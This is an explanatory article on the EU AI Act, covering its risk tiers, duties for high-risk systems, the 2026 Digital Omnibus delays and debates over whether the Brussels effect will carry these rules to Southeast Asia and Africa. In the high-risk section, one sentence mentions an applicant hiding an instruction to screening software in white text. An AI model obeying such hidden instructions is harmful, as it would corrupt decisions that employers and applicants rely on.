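# Will EU AI safety rules spread to Southeast Asian and African regulators?

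## What the EU AI Act requires

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, as a regulation, applies directly in all 27 member states. Its duties take effect in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote parts of the Act and postponed its strictest rules. Many people expected other countries to copy the Act, as many had copied EU data protection law. Whether regulators in Southeast Asia and Africa adopt its requirements depends partly on what the Act requires, of whom and when.

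The Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers, which Article 3 defines. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, gives the current text. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A company that sells recruitment software is a provider, and an employer that buys the software is a deployer.

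### The tiers

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes four tiers: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with a transparency duty, and everything else, on which the Act places no duties. The last tier is by far the largest, so a country that copied the whole Act would still place no duties on most AI systems. This tier includes spam filters and AI in video games. According to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the estimate at the time of the original proposal was that 85% of AI systems would fall into it.

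The Commission counts nine banned practices. Eight have been illegal since February 2025:

- manipulation or deception that causes significant harm;
- exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in a harmful way;
- social scoring;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone;
- scraping facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases;
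- inferring emotions at work or in education;
- sorting people by their biometric data to deduce traits such as race or religion;
- live biometric identification by police in public places.

The Act's bans are narrower than their labels suggest. Social scoring is illegal only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. Police may use live facial recognition to search for missing people, prevent an imminent attack or find suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

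The Omnibus added a ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it.

Two annexes determine which systems are high-risk. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services (including credit scoring), law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. AI inside one of these products is high-risk if it serves as a safety component and the product needs an outside safety check.

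Transparency duties are much lighter. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect it. Deployers must label deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Their providers must meet transparency and copyright duties, including publishing a summary of the training content. Providers of models that may pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks.

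### One high-risk system, step by step

If a software firm in Manila sells an employer in Munich a CV screener, the tool might score each application against the job description and show the recruiter the top five candidates. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies such a tool as high-risk even where recruiters can review and override the ranking, because the ranking is still a primary input to their decision. *Employment Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, likewise concludes that employers do not change the classification merely by putting a human in the loop.

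Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform, for example, a narrow procedural task. The Commission includes software that only organises CVs into a searchable database. Systems that profile individuals never qualify, according to *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. A provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system.

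The Manila firm's screener scores people, so the firm must meet the full list of duties. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, another law firm's summary, begins with risk management, a continuous process to identify, document and reduce the risks the system creates. For a screener the obvious risk is discrimination, and the Commission's example is a tool that ranks candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities too low.

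The firm must also train, validate and test the system on relevant, representative, high-quality data. A screener trained on ten years of one company's hiring decisions may have learned that company's prejudices. To look for them, the firm may need to know which applicants are disabled or belong to an ethnic minority, but EU data protection law normally makes this difficult. The amended Act allows providers to process such sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and no other data would do. They must delete it afterwards.

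The firm must then write technical documentation detailed enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. The system must also log its operation automatically, and the provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A screener would probably have to record which applications it received and which scores it gave, so that someone can trace a disputed rejection.

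The firm must design the screener so that a person can supervise it, and give the employer clear information on how to use it. The employer must then provide this human oversight. The screener must also be accurate, robust and secure against attacks, such as an applicant hiding an instruction to the software in white text on a white page.

Apart from the six months, hardly any of these requirements come with a number. The Act does not set an error rate for CV screeners or a size for a representative sample. European technical standards are supposed to supply that detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A government elsewhere that copied only the text of the Act would be copying fairly general instructions.

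The firm now has to show that its high-risk system meets these requirements, a process the Act calls conformity assessment. For the CV screener, the firm carries out the assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor, as the European Union confirmed in the recitals of the Omnibus. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law.

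activeMind.legal's *Article 16*, an online copy of the provision on providers' duties, lists the remaining formalities. The firm must have a quality management system, meaning internal procedures that keep its work in line with the Act. It must also draw up an EU declaration of conformity, put the CE marking (also found on toys and electrical goods across Europe) on the AI system or its accompanying documents, and register the system. Legally, the CE marking is the provider's own statement that the system conforms, though it is easily mistaken for a public authority's approval. A CV screener can carry the marking without any outsider having examined it.

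After selling the screener, the firm must monitor how it performs, correct faults and report serious incidents. These include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, so discrimination against applicants could qualify. If the firm later changes the system substantially, it may have to repeat the assessment. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, Eduverse's annotated online copy of the Act, lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of these duties, and up to €35 million or 7% for a banned practice. Applicants can complain to the authorities and obtain an explanation of a decision based on the screener.

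### Firms outside the EU

The Manila firm has to do all this because Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are located. Before a foreign provider sells a high-risk system in the EU, it must appoint a representative established there, so that authorities have someone to contact. *High-risk AI systems*, by the law firm CMS, adds that anyone importing a foreign HR tool into the EU must check that it bears the CE marking.

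Article 2 also covers foreign providers and deployers who sell nothing in the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". If the firm in Manila kept its software at home, used it to run a recruitment service, and sent the employer in Munich only a shortlist of names, it would still fall under the Act. If it ranked applicants for a bank in Manila and nobody in the EU used the result, the Act would not apply.

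It is unclear how far this second rule reaches. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) finds that Article 2 differs from the recital that explains it. The recital concerns output "intended to be used" in the EU, but the article does not mention intention. Read literally, the article could apply to a provider in Nairobi whose customer sent a result to Europe without the provider's knowledge. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but cannot override its articles, so a foreign firm cannot be sure that the recital's wording protects it.

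The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or to those developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or are subject to transparency requirements.

Article 2 applies the Act to firms, and sometimes to foreign public bodies that use AI, but it does not oblige any government to change its law. A Philippine company can therefore have to answer to European authorities for the whole list of duties while the Philippine regulator has no similar rule and no role in enforcing the Act.

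### The calendar after the Digital Omnibus

Under the original timetable, the Annex III rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 and the rules for AI in regulated products from a year later. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved both dates.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
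| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the start of enforcement by EU and national authorities |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material; marking duty for generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

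According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the rules were delayed because the technical standards and many of the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the rules were not ready. The Commission had wanted to tie the new start date to its own finding that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). As the law stands, the rules will start in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist by then.

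Even after that date, many systems will be exempt. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the rules start, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Manila firm therefore has a reason to make its first sale in Munich before 2 December 2027. It is hard to judge how much this would help, because recruitment software tends to change often. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

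The Omnibus left the tiers and the core duties of high-risk providers in place. Its other changes are smaller:

- AI in machinery leaves the direct scope of the high-risk rules, and the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law.
- Employers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI knowledge among their staff, only to take measures that support it.
- Some reliefs for small companies now extend to somewhat larger ones.
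- The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, gains exclusive supervision of most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model underneath.

The law firm Cooley calls the package "targeted relief, not a general reset", which seems a fair description of the text. The delay may matter more to foreign regulators than the amendments. As of December 2026, the high-risk rules, the most detailed part of the Act, do not yet bind any provider, so there is no enforcement record to learn from.

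Neither Southeast Asia nor Africa has a body that could pass a law like the AI Act for its whole region. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has eleven members, works by consensus and has no legislature. The African Union issues strategies and treaties that its 55 members may adopt or ignore. Each country therefore decides for itself whether to adopt similar rules.

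## What it means for a rule to spread

European rules can spread even to countries whose governments decide for themselves. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University in New York, named this the Brussels effect and argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can regulate world markets on its own, without treaties or threats. A company that wants European customers has to meet European rules. If making one version of its product is cheaper than making two, it sells the European version everywhere, including in countries that never passed those rules. The idea extends the older "California effect," in which companies had to meet California's strict environmental and consumer rules to sell there, and some then applied those rules across the United States.

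EU lawmakers cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the AI Act quickly, according to *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a 2022 Brookings analysis by Alex Engler.

### Bradford's five conditions

Not every EU rule travels. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, named five conditions for the effect.

The market must be so large that firms cannot afford to leave it. Its share of a firm's sales matters too. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expect firms to sell the European version elsewhere more often when Europe is a larger part of their business. A recruitment software firm with one customer in Munich and forty in Manila has little reason to design all its products to European rules.

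The regulator also needs capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them. It must also want strict rules, because a firm that follows the EU's rules will not satisfy another country's stricter ones. According to Bradford, there is no comparable Washington effect because the United States has had the market and the capacity but has not wanted strict rules since the 1990s.

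The rules must also apply to something that cannot move away. A bank can shift its trading to another country if regulation becomes too heavy, but it cannot move its German customers. Siegmann and Anderljung add that the rules must not drive off buyers by making products worse or more expensive. They cite a European Commission estimate that the draft AI Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and an earlier study's estimate of up to 17%.

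Finally, the product must be hard to split by market. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said this condition matters most to the analysis and gave several reasons why a firm might keep to one version. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. A firm may find it technically difficult to treat one group of users' data differently, or may lose economies of scale if it makes two versions. Some firms could easily make two but do not want customers elsewhere to feel they get less protection than Europeans.

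Many firms give Europeans one version of a website and everyone else another, even in data protection, the most famous example of the Brussels effect. Cookie banners, for instance, are easy to show in some countries and not others. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared how 525 popular websites treated visitors in different countries. It found that 28% showed a banner in every country, while many others showed one mainly to visitors in the EU. On average, the sites also made 50.5% fewer connections to tracking companies when the visitor was in Germany or Spain than when the visitor was outside the EU.

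### Firms and governments

Bradford distinguishes two stages. In the de facto effect, firms apply EU rules outside the EU because it suits them. In the de jure effect, other governments write similar rules into their own law. The first can lead to the second because an exporter that has already paid to meet EU rules has a reason to lobby its government to impose the same costs on its domestic competitors.

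If firms have adjusted before a country adopts the law, Bradford argues, the problem of implementing it "is solved from the outset". But often the country never adopts it. American companies have followed EU rules on competition, privacy and food safety for years while American law remained different. Where the law doesn't follow, a Ghanaian or Indonesian customer of a multinational may get some European protection, but customers of purely local firms get none, and the local regulator gains no powers.

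Governments can also copy EU law without any push from firms. In the 2021 interview, Bradford said that EU rules are precise, detailed and available in many languages, which makes them easier for countries whose agencies and courts have fewer skilled staff to adopt.

Because people use "Brussels effect" for all of this, the legal scholar Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four effects:

1. The EU applies its own law to firms abroad, as Article 2 of the AI Act does.
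2. Legislatures elsewhere copy EU law.
3. Companies choose to follow EU rules in their operations worldwide.
4. The EU gets its rules into international agreements and technical standards, which other countries then adopt.

Greenleaf says data protection laws modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) spread worldwide because legislatures copied it, not because of the corporate behaviour that Bradford's theory mainly describes.

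The division helps in reading a statistic from July 2026. According to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026), the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined data on 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act in their governance disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation saw this as evidence of a Brussels effect. But many of these companies presumably sell in Europe, so the Act applies to them anyway, and a company that cites a law has not necessarily changed its products in Jakarta. By contrast, *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among the AI companies it covered, only Mistral, which is French, explicitly referred to the Act in its privacy documents. Neither study looked at whether products had changed.

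### Four levels of adoption

A law can also spread on paper only. To judge what a country has taken from the EU, it helps to separate four levels.

| Level | What the country has adopted | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The EU's terms and categories, such as "high-risk" and "provider" | The text of the law |
| Duties | Binding obligations on firms, similar to the EU's | Obligations in force, detailed enough to follow |
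| Institutions | Bodies that set standards, assess products and supervise firms | A named authority with staff, money and legal powers |
| Enforcement | Regulators who use those powers | Inspections, orders, fines, products taken off the market |

Suppose the parliament of Tavania, an invented country, passes an AI law. It sorts AI systems into the EU's tiers and lists recruitment software as high-risk, in almost the same words as the AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks "in accordance with regulations issued by the minister". Three years later the minister has not issued any. The law names the telecoms regulator as supervisor, but the regulator has no budget for the job and nobody on its staff has ever examined a machine-learning system. Tavania would appear on a map of countries with EU-style AI laws, but a CV screener there still scores women too low, and its provider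 is not breaking any rule.

Laws can stall at any of these levels. Siegmann and Anderljung note that more than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, but it led to little litigation even in the EU, so the copies may have changed little.

The United Kingdom got further with its version of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, reports that the British regulator formally designated Apple and Google under the new law, which allowed it to impose binding requirements. It then accepted non-binding commitments from both companies instead. Britain had the wording, the duties and the institution, but stopped short of enforcement. Lack of capacity hardly explains this, since few countries have better-resourced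 regulators.

If a country has strict AI rules but borrowed nothing from the EU, that is not a case of EU rules spreading.

### The argument in five premises

The full case for expecting the AI Act's requirements to take hold in a country outside the EU needs five things to be true:

1. Enough of the firms that operate in the country must meet EU rules.
2. These firms find one version of their product cheaper than two.
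3. The firms, or the EU itself, then press the government to align its law.
4. The government adopts the duties as well as the wording.
5. Its regulators can enforce them.

The weakest link may be the third, in which firms that have adjusted to an EU rule get other governments to adopt it. Siegmann and Anderljung found that research had demonstrated this for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme. Most of the better evidence concerns American and Californian rules. They also thought it implausible that the EU would use trade conditions or similar pressure to spread the AI Act.

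A rule can spread without the first three premises, since governments can copy a law simply because they think it is good. Siegmann and Anderljung consider such copying plausible for AI, especially in countries that are smaller than the United States and China, need compatibility with EU rules and have no large AI companies to object. Most countries in Southeast Asia and Africa fit this description. The EU can also promote its rules through international negotiations and standards bodies.

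The last two premises are necessary however a country comes to adopt the law. A country that takes the short cut also loses the advantage Bradford described, because its firms have not already adjusted, so the regulator has to start from nothing.

#### Which products would change

Siegmann and Anderljung made the most detailed prediction about the first two premises. They wrote in August 2022 about the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act, before ChatGPT was released and before the Act had rules for general-purpose models. They expected companies to follow EU rules abroad for some high-risk systems, most likely medical devices, software for managing workers, certain legal technology and some biometric systems. Large American technology companies seemed most likely to do this.

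Their reasoning depends on when in development a firm has to make a change. If an EU requirement affects a basic design choice, a firm that wants two versions must split the product early and maintain both. If it affects only a surface feature, the firm can turn that feature on for Europeans alone. They therefore expected the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot to spread little, unless customers came to see the notice as a sign of quality. They also expected less spread for rules on credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. Bans would rarely spread through firms, since a firm can withdraw a product from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

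They did expect requirements such as risk management and record-keeping to spread, partly because a firm that has set up such a system can reuse it cheaply. This seems right, but it is a modest kind of spread. The Manila firm could reuse the risk analysis it wrote for Munich when it sells to a Philippine bank, but nobody in the Philippines would have a right to see it.

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, the political scientist Ben Crum (2025) is more doubtful that firms will stick to one version. He argues that the theory worked for internet platforms because a few global companies run them and cannot easily separate one region's users from another's. AI applications are more like plug-ins, because customers can swap one model for another, and software developers or car makers adapt the system to each use. They can therefore adapt it to each market too.

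*The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) offers a partial answer. Many applications run on models from a handful of suppliers, and a small firm cannot build a European version of another company's model. The two arguments are compatible if models and applications are considered separately. Changes to an underlying model would tend to reach everyone, while changes to an application need not. The CV screener's duties on logs, instructions and human oversight apply mostly to the application.

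#### Whether governments could run the same system

Marco Almada, a legal scholar who has written several papers on the Act's influence abroad, focuses on the last two premises. In *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (2025), he notes that the Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes and relies on market surveillance authorities in 27 countries, the Commission's AI Office and European standards bodies. The EU modelled the Act on its product safety laws so that institutions with decades of experience could enforce it. A country without those institutions might copy the Act's text but lack the means to enforce the parts that need technical expertise.

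Almada also suggests that such a country might copy it anyway in order to rely on the work of European regulators. This could help with a product that is also sold in Europe, but not with a credit-scoring app that a Kenyan start-up sells only in Kenya, because no European authority will examine it.

In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) calls missing expertise a form of "friction" and distinguishes it from active resistance. Firms might lobby against EU-style rules as well as for them, and governments that care about digital sovereignty might deliberately avoid the EU's model. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites critics who have similar worries about economically developing countries, where social norms and economic conditions also differ from Europe's.

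The published version of Almada's longer study, *The EU AI Act in a global perspective* (2026), concludes that copying the Act "might be neither necessary nor sufficient" for most countries to deal with local concerns. Almada still expects some looser influence, where a country may write its own text but adopt the EU's practice of sorting AI systems by risk and leaving the detail to technical standards. On the four-level test, this would count as little more than shared wording unless binding duties came with it.

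Crum reaches a similar conclusion from a different theory, experimentalist governance, in which governments that face the same uncertain problem each try something, watch one another and copy what works. The AI Act is then one experiment among many, and the EU may learn from others as much as they learn from it. Crum points out that the Act mostly sets procedures and leaves the standards for later, which makes it hard to copy as a finished model. The main exception is the list of banned practices, which is concrete enough for other legislatures to borrow. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that companies would spread the bans, but Crum is talking about parliaments, so the two views do not conflict.

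#### Whether copying would help

Almada and Radu describe a different problem that would remain even if all five premises held. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the AI Act mainly on its power over the single market and treated AI as a product. Product safety law works best for harms whose likelihood and severity can be estimated. It handles a faulty medical scanner better than a system that treats people unfairly in ways that are hard to measure. It also leaves many details to private standards bodies, which are used to technical questions, not questions about rights.

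Most national parliaments do not have this constraint and could protect rights directly, so by copying the Act they would take on a limit that exists only because of how the EU works. Almada mentions two alternatives that put more weight on individual rights: Brazil's AI bill and the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The objection is weaker if a government would otherwise have no AI law, because a product safety law with gaps is probably still an improvement.

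### The copies so far

The first counts found few copies of the EU's AI Act. In a 2025 study for CEPA, Anda Bologa found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting comparable frameworks. Peru had two AI laws that echoed the EU's, though analysts doubted that it had the means to oversee them. Norway was adopting the Act itself, but as a member of the European Economic Area it adopts most EU market law anyway. Britain, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland and Singapore had chosen lighter approaches. Singapore was the only country from Southeast Asia or Africa that Bologa discussed.

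Even this short list was slightly generous, because Canada's bill had already lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, shows how far a law can depart from the EU's while using its vocabulary. It refers to risk and transparency, but a developer of a "high-impact" system only has to file a risk review with a ministry. Fines are capped at 30 million won, about €21,000, while the EU's maximum for a banned practice is more than a thousand times higher. Most providers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the EU's AI Act assess themselves, so Bologa overstates the difference when contrasting South Korea's risk review with compulsory outside audits in the EU.

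Bologa attributes the low number to factors including the Act's complexity, the cost of complying before a product goes on sale, and the EU acting before international talks had produced a common approach. Bologa also acknowledges that a major AI scandal could change this quickly.

Vietnam joined the list in December 2025, when it passed an AI law with risk tiers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the AI laws of three US states together move American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. It is hard to know how much of this the EU caused. As Siegmann and Anderljung warned in 2022, a government whose law resembles the EU's may have copied it or may have responded to the same problem.

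## How access to the European market changes products elsewhere

The first two premises in the case for a Brussels effect are that enough firms are required to meet EU rules and that these firms find one version of a product cheaper than two. Both depend partly on figures, some of which are missing for Southeast Asia and Africa.

### Who sells AI to Europe

There seems to be no published estimate of how much AI software the EU buys from firms in either region. Trade statistics are little help because they sort computer services by type, so licences for a CV screener and an accounting program fall in the same category.

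Most of these exports would probably not face the strict duties. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), which accompanied the draft Act, estimated that 5–15% of all AI applications would be high-risk. If AI exports from Hanoi or Lagos have a similar mix, roughly one in ten would be high-risk.

Many firms that earn money from European AI would not be providers. If a software firm in Hanoi writes a hiring tool to order for a Dutch company that sells it under its own name, the Dutch company is the provider, and the Hanoi firm is accountable only to its client.

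Data labelling works in much the same way. A Nairobi firm might mark tumours on X-rays for a German maker of medical scanners. The Act makes the manufacturer responsible for how its training data is prepared, so the manufacturer will probably write instructions, spot checks and record-keeping into the contract. If the Nairobi firm ignores these terms, it may lose the client, but no European authority will fine it. The terms also don't apply to its work for other clients, such as a Kenyan bank. However, Article 2 can directly cover an outsourcing firm that runs AI itself and sends the results to Europe.

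That leaves local exporters with their own AI products, like the Manila firm with its CV screener. Siegmann and Anderljung give another example, a foreign firm that assesses medical risks for a European insurer. Ho Chi Minh City, Cape Town and Nairobi surely have some firms like these, but probably not many.

American and Chinese companies supply most of the AI used in Southeast Asia and Africa, and they have much more to lose in Europe than there. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market, and two of the methods they considered gave 20% and 22%. A large American company is unlikely to give up that market. But Kenya and the Philippines account for a small part of its sales, so its managers will have bigger markets in mind when they decide whether to sell the European version there.

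Chinese companies may be more comfortable maintaining several versions of a product. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that companies often already make products specifically for the Chinese market. A developer that maintains separate products for home and abroad has the staff and habits to add a European one.

The first premise therefore holds for the big foreign suppliers and, as far as anyone can tell, for only a few local firms.

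### What compliance costs

The European Commission published its cost forecasts with the draft Act in April 2021. It assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, and estimated how many hours it would take to meet each requirement.

| Requirement | Forecast cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | €2,763 | Provider, per system |
| Documentation and logs | €4,390 | Provider, per system |
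| Information for customers | €3,627 | Provider, per system |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Only providers that do not already test for these |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | The customer, every year |

These add up to €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost. Critics of the Act often quoted this 17% estimate, but it applies only to a company that would otherwise do none of this work. One think tank applied it to all AI spending and calculated a cost of more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that carried out the underlying study with two consultancies, called that figure a gross exaggeration in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

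The Commission's own figure for providers was much lower. The Commission left out the cost of accuracy, because firms have to make their products work anyway, and the cost of human oversight, because the customer pays for it. It then subtracted about a third for things firms would do without a law. This left €6,000–7,000 per system, which it rounded to 4–5% of investment. Checks by an outside body would add 2–5%. Credit scorers and hiring tools do not need these checks, so their providers would avoid the extra cost.

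The forecast leaves out a large cost, the quality management system that providers of high-risk systems need. CEPS estimated that building one from scratch costs €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. Commission staff excluded this because they thought most companies that make AI already had one. Ben Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, disagreed and counted it, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). The Commission is surely right about a large medical device company, but Mueller's figure looks more accurate for a start-up with fifteen employees. However, the Commission has since proposed a simplified system for all small and medium-sized firms.

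Later estimates add little. In October 2026 the Korean news site Wikitree was still quoting about €29,300 a year per system (송, 2026, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*). That is almost exactly the 2021 total, so it is probably the old forecast. However, when the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in 2025, it used a survey of companies to estimate that costs would be about a third higher if the technical standards were not ready.

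These are all early forecasts, and the Commission based them on average EU wages. Engineers in Nairobi cost less to hire, but European law firms charge Kenyan clients the same rates as their other clients.

### One version or two

Suppose a firm has paid these costs and now has a version of its product that it can legally sell in the EU. It can sell that version everywhere, or keep a second one for other markets. It will keep one version if

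M > L

where M is what it costs each year to maintain a second version, and L is the profit the firm loses each year by selling the European version outside Europe. L has two parts: the extra cost of serving each customer under European rules, and the profit from customers who leave because the product has become more expensive or less useful.

Some firms never get this far, because the European market is not worth the cost of entering.

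#### A credit-scoring firm in Nairobi

A hypothetical firm uses mobile payment records to score borrowers for forty Kenyan lenders. A lender in Lisbon offers it a contract worth €60,000 a year in profit before compliance costs. If compliance costs only €7,000, as the Commission forecast, signing would be worthwhile. But if the firm has no quality management system, maintaining one would cost €71,400 a year by CEPS' estimate, which is more than the contract's profit. Even if lower Kenyan wages halved all of CEPS' figures, the firm would need four to seven years to earn back the set-up cost. It would probably turn the contract down, and nothing would change for borrowers in Kenya.

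Suppose the firm does have such a system and signs. Portuguese borrowers do not have Kenyan mobile payment records, so the firm has to build a new model on different data. It now has two versions, and M is close to zero.

A credit-scoring firm with separate models for Portugal and Kenya would have to prepare data and write documents a second time if it also applied the European duties to its Kenyan model. The forty lenders using that model would also need staff to oversee the scores. At the Commission's rate of €5,000–8,000 per customer, this oversight would cost €200,000–320,000 a year, or €20,000–32,000 even at a tenth of European wages. The firm will therefore apply the European rules only in Portugal.

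This fits Siegmann and Anderljung's view that credit scoring is a regional market, in which few companies check consumers' credit in more than one country. They argue that EU chemicals regulation changed products worldwide because a few global companies dominate the trade, while EU metals regulation had no such effect because metal producers mostly sell within their own region.

#### A hiring-software firm in Ho Chi Minh City

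A firm that sells CV screening software is more likely to keep a single version. It might have sixty customers in Vietnam, each worth €2,000 a year in profit, and six in the EU, all using the same program and model, which reads CVs in English. Maintaining a separate version for Vietnam would take half an engineer's time, at a cost of perhaps €15,000 a year.

Most of the European work costs very little to extend because the firm has already built the logs, written the documentation and set up risk tracking. It might want to repeat its bias tests on Vietnamese applicants, which would cost about €2,800 at the Commission's rate for data work. That is much less than €15,000, so Vietnamese employers get the same logged, documented and tested software as German ones.

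Now suppose the firm meets the human oversight requirement by making recruiters open every CV before the software rejects anyone. Some Vietnamese customers will find this slow and move to a competitor. If eight leave, the firm loses €16,000 a year, more than a second version would cost. But a setting that turns the review off outside the EU might cost only €1,000 a year to maintain. Losing a single customer, worth €2,000 a year, would be enough to justify adding it.

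The firm's size, prices and wages are invented, and different figures would change the thresholds. But the example shows why a firm is likely to make this choice separately for each requirement. Documentation is a fixed cost, and a firm can reuse a risk analysis for its sixtieth customer at almost no extra cost. A restriction on what the product does reduces revenue in every market where customers would rather not have it.

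The Commission's 2021 analysis acknowledged that a European company selling only outside the EU would not have to meet the requirements. It gave the example of a recruitment tool that might be profitable only if its provider did not have to stop it from discriminating against women.

### Where one version is likely

In a 2022 Brookings analysis, Alex Engler reached a similar conclusion by looking at how companies build different kinds of AI. Engler expected a worldwide effect in some areas and little in others.

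Regulated products such as cars, medical devices and industrial robots were the clearest candidates for spreading EU rules to other markets. A factory makes them on one production line, and a second line for products sold outside the EU would need its own testing and safety procedures. Engler added that foreign manufacturers and governments would help write the detailed standards, so the rules that spread would not be purely European.

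Online platforms were also likely to change everywhere. LinkedIn, for example, recommends job candidates using one worldwide network, so its engineers cannot easily maintain a separate model for Europe.

A company that adapts its software to each customer, such as one that builds hiring tools for multinationals, may train one model per job and per language. Engler expected such a company to follow the Act only for its European models, though it might keep logs everywhere, since it can reuse the logging it has built and may find the records useful. Without a regulator watching, it might clean its data and test its models less carefully outside Europe, and human oversight and active quality management there would often be too expensive.

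Siegmann and Anderljung were more optimistic about testing and thought the accuracy and robustness requirements were among the most likely to spread. The difference seems to depend on how many models a firm has. The firm in Ho Chi Minh City has one model, so a test for Munich is also a test for Hanoi. If it trained a separate model in Vietnamese, the European test would not cover that model, and no law would require the firm to pay for a second test.

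Customers can also influence whether products change outside the EU. If a German carmaker uses the same staff management software in Stuttgart and Bangkok, it may want one compliant product for both. Engler thought the vendor might then comply everywhere, but might equally charge more for use in the EU.

Unlike Siegmann and Anderljung, he also expected most websites to tell visitors worldwide when they are talking to a chatbot, because the notice is cheap to add. Phone apps are less likely to show the notice in every country, since many companies already make separate apps for different countries.

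### What companies have done so far

Nobody can yet observe how companies respond to the postponed high-risk rules, but there is more evidence on how large AI companies react to EU digital law in general. They often withhold a product from Europe for a while instead of changing it.

CEPA reported that Google launched AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, in the United States in May 2024 and then extended them to more than 100 countries, but not to Europe. Google began offering them in Germany, Italy, Spain and several other European countries in March 2025. Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's video generator Sora among the tools that Europeans could reach only through a VPN, which hides a user's location. OpenAI made Sora available in Europe less than six weeks later, at the end of February.

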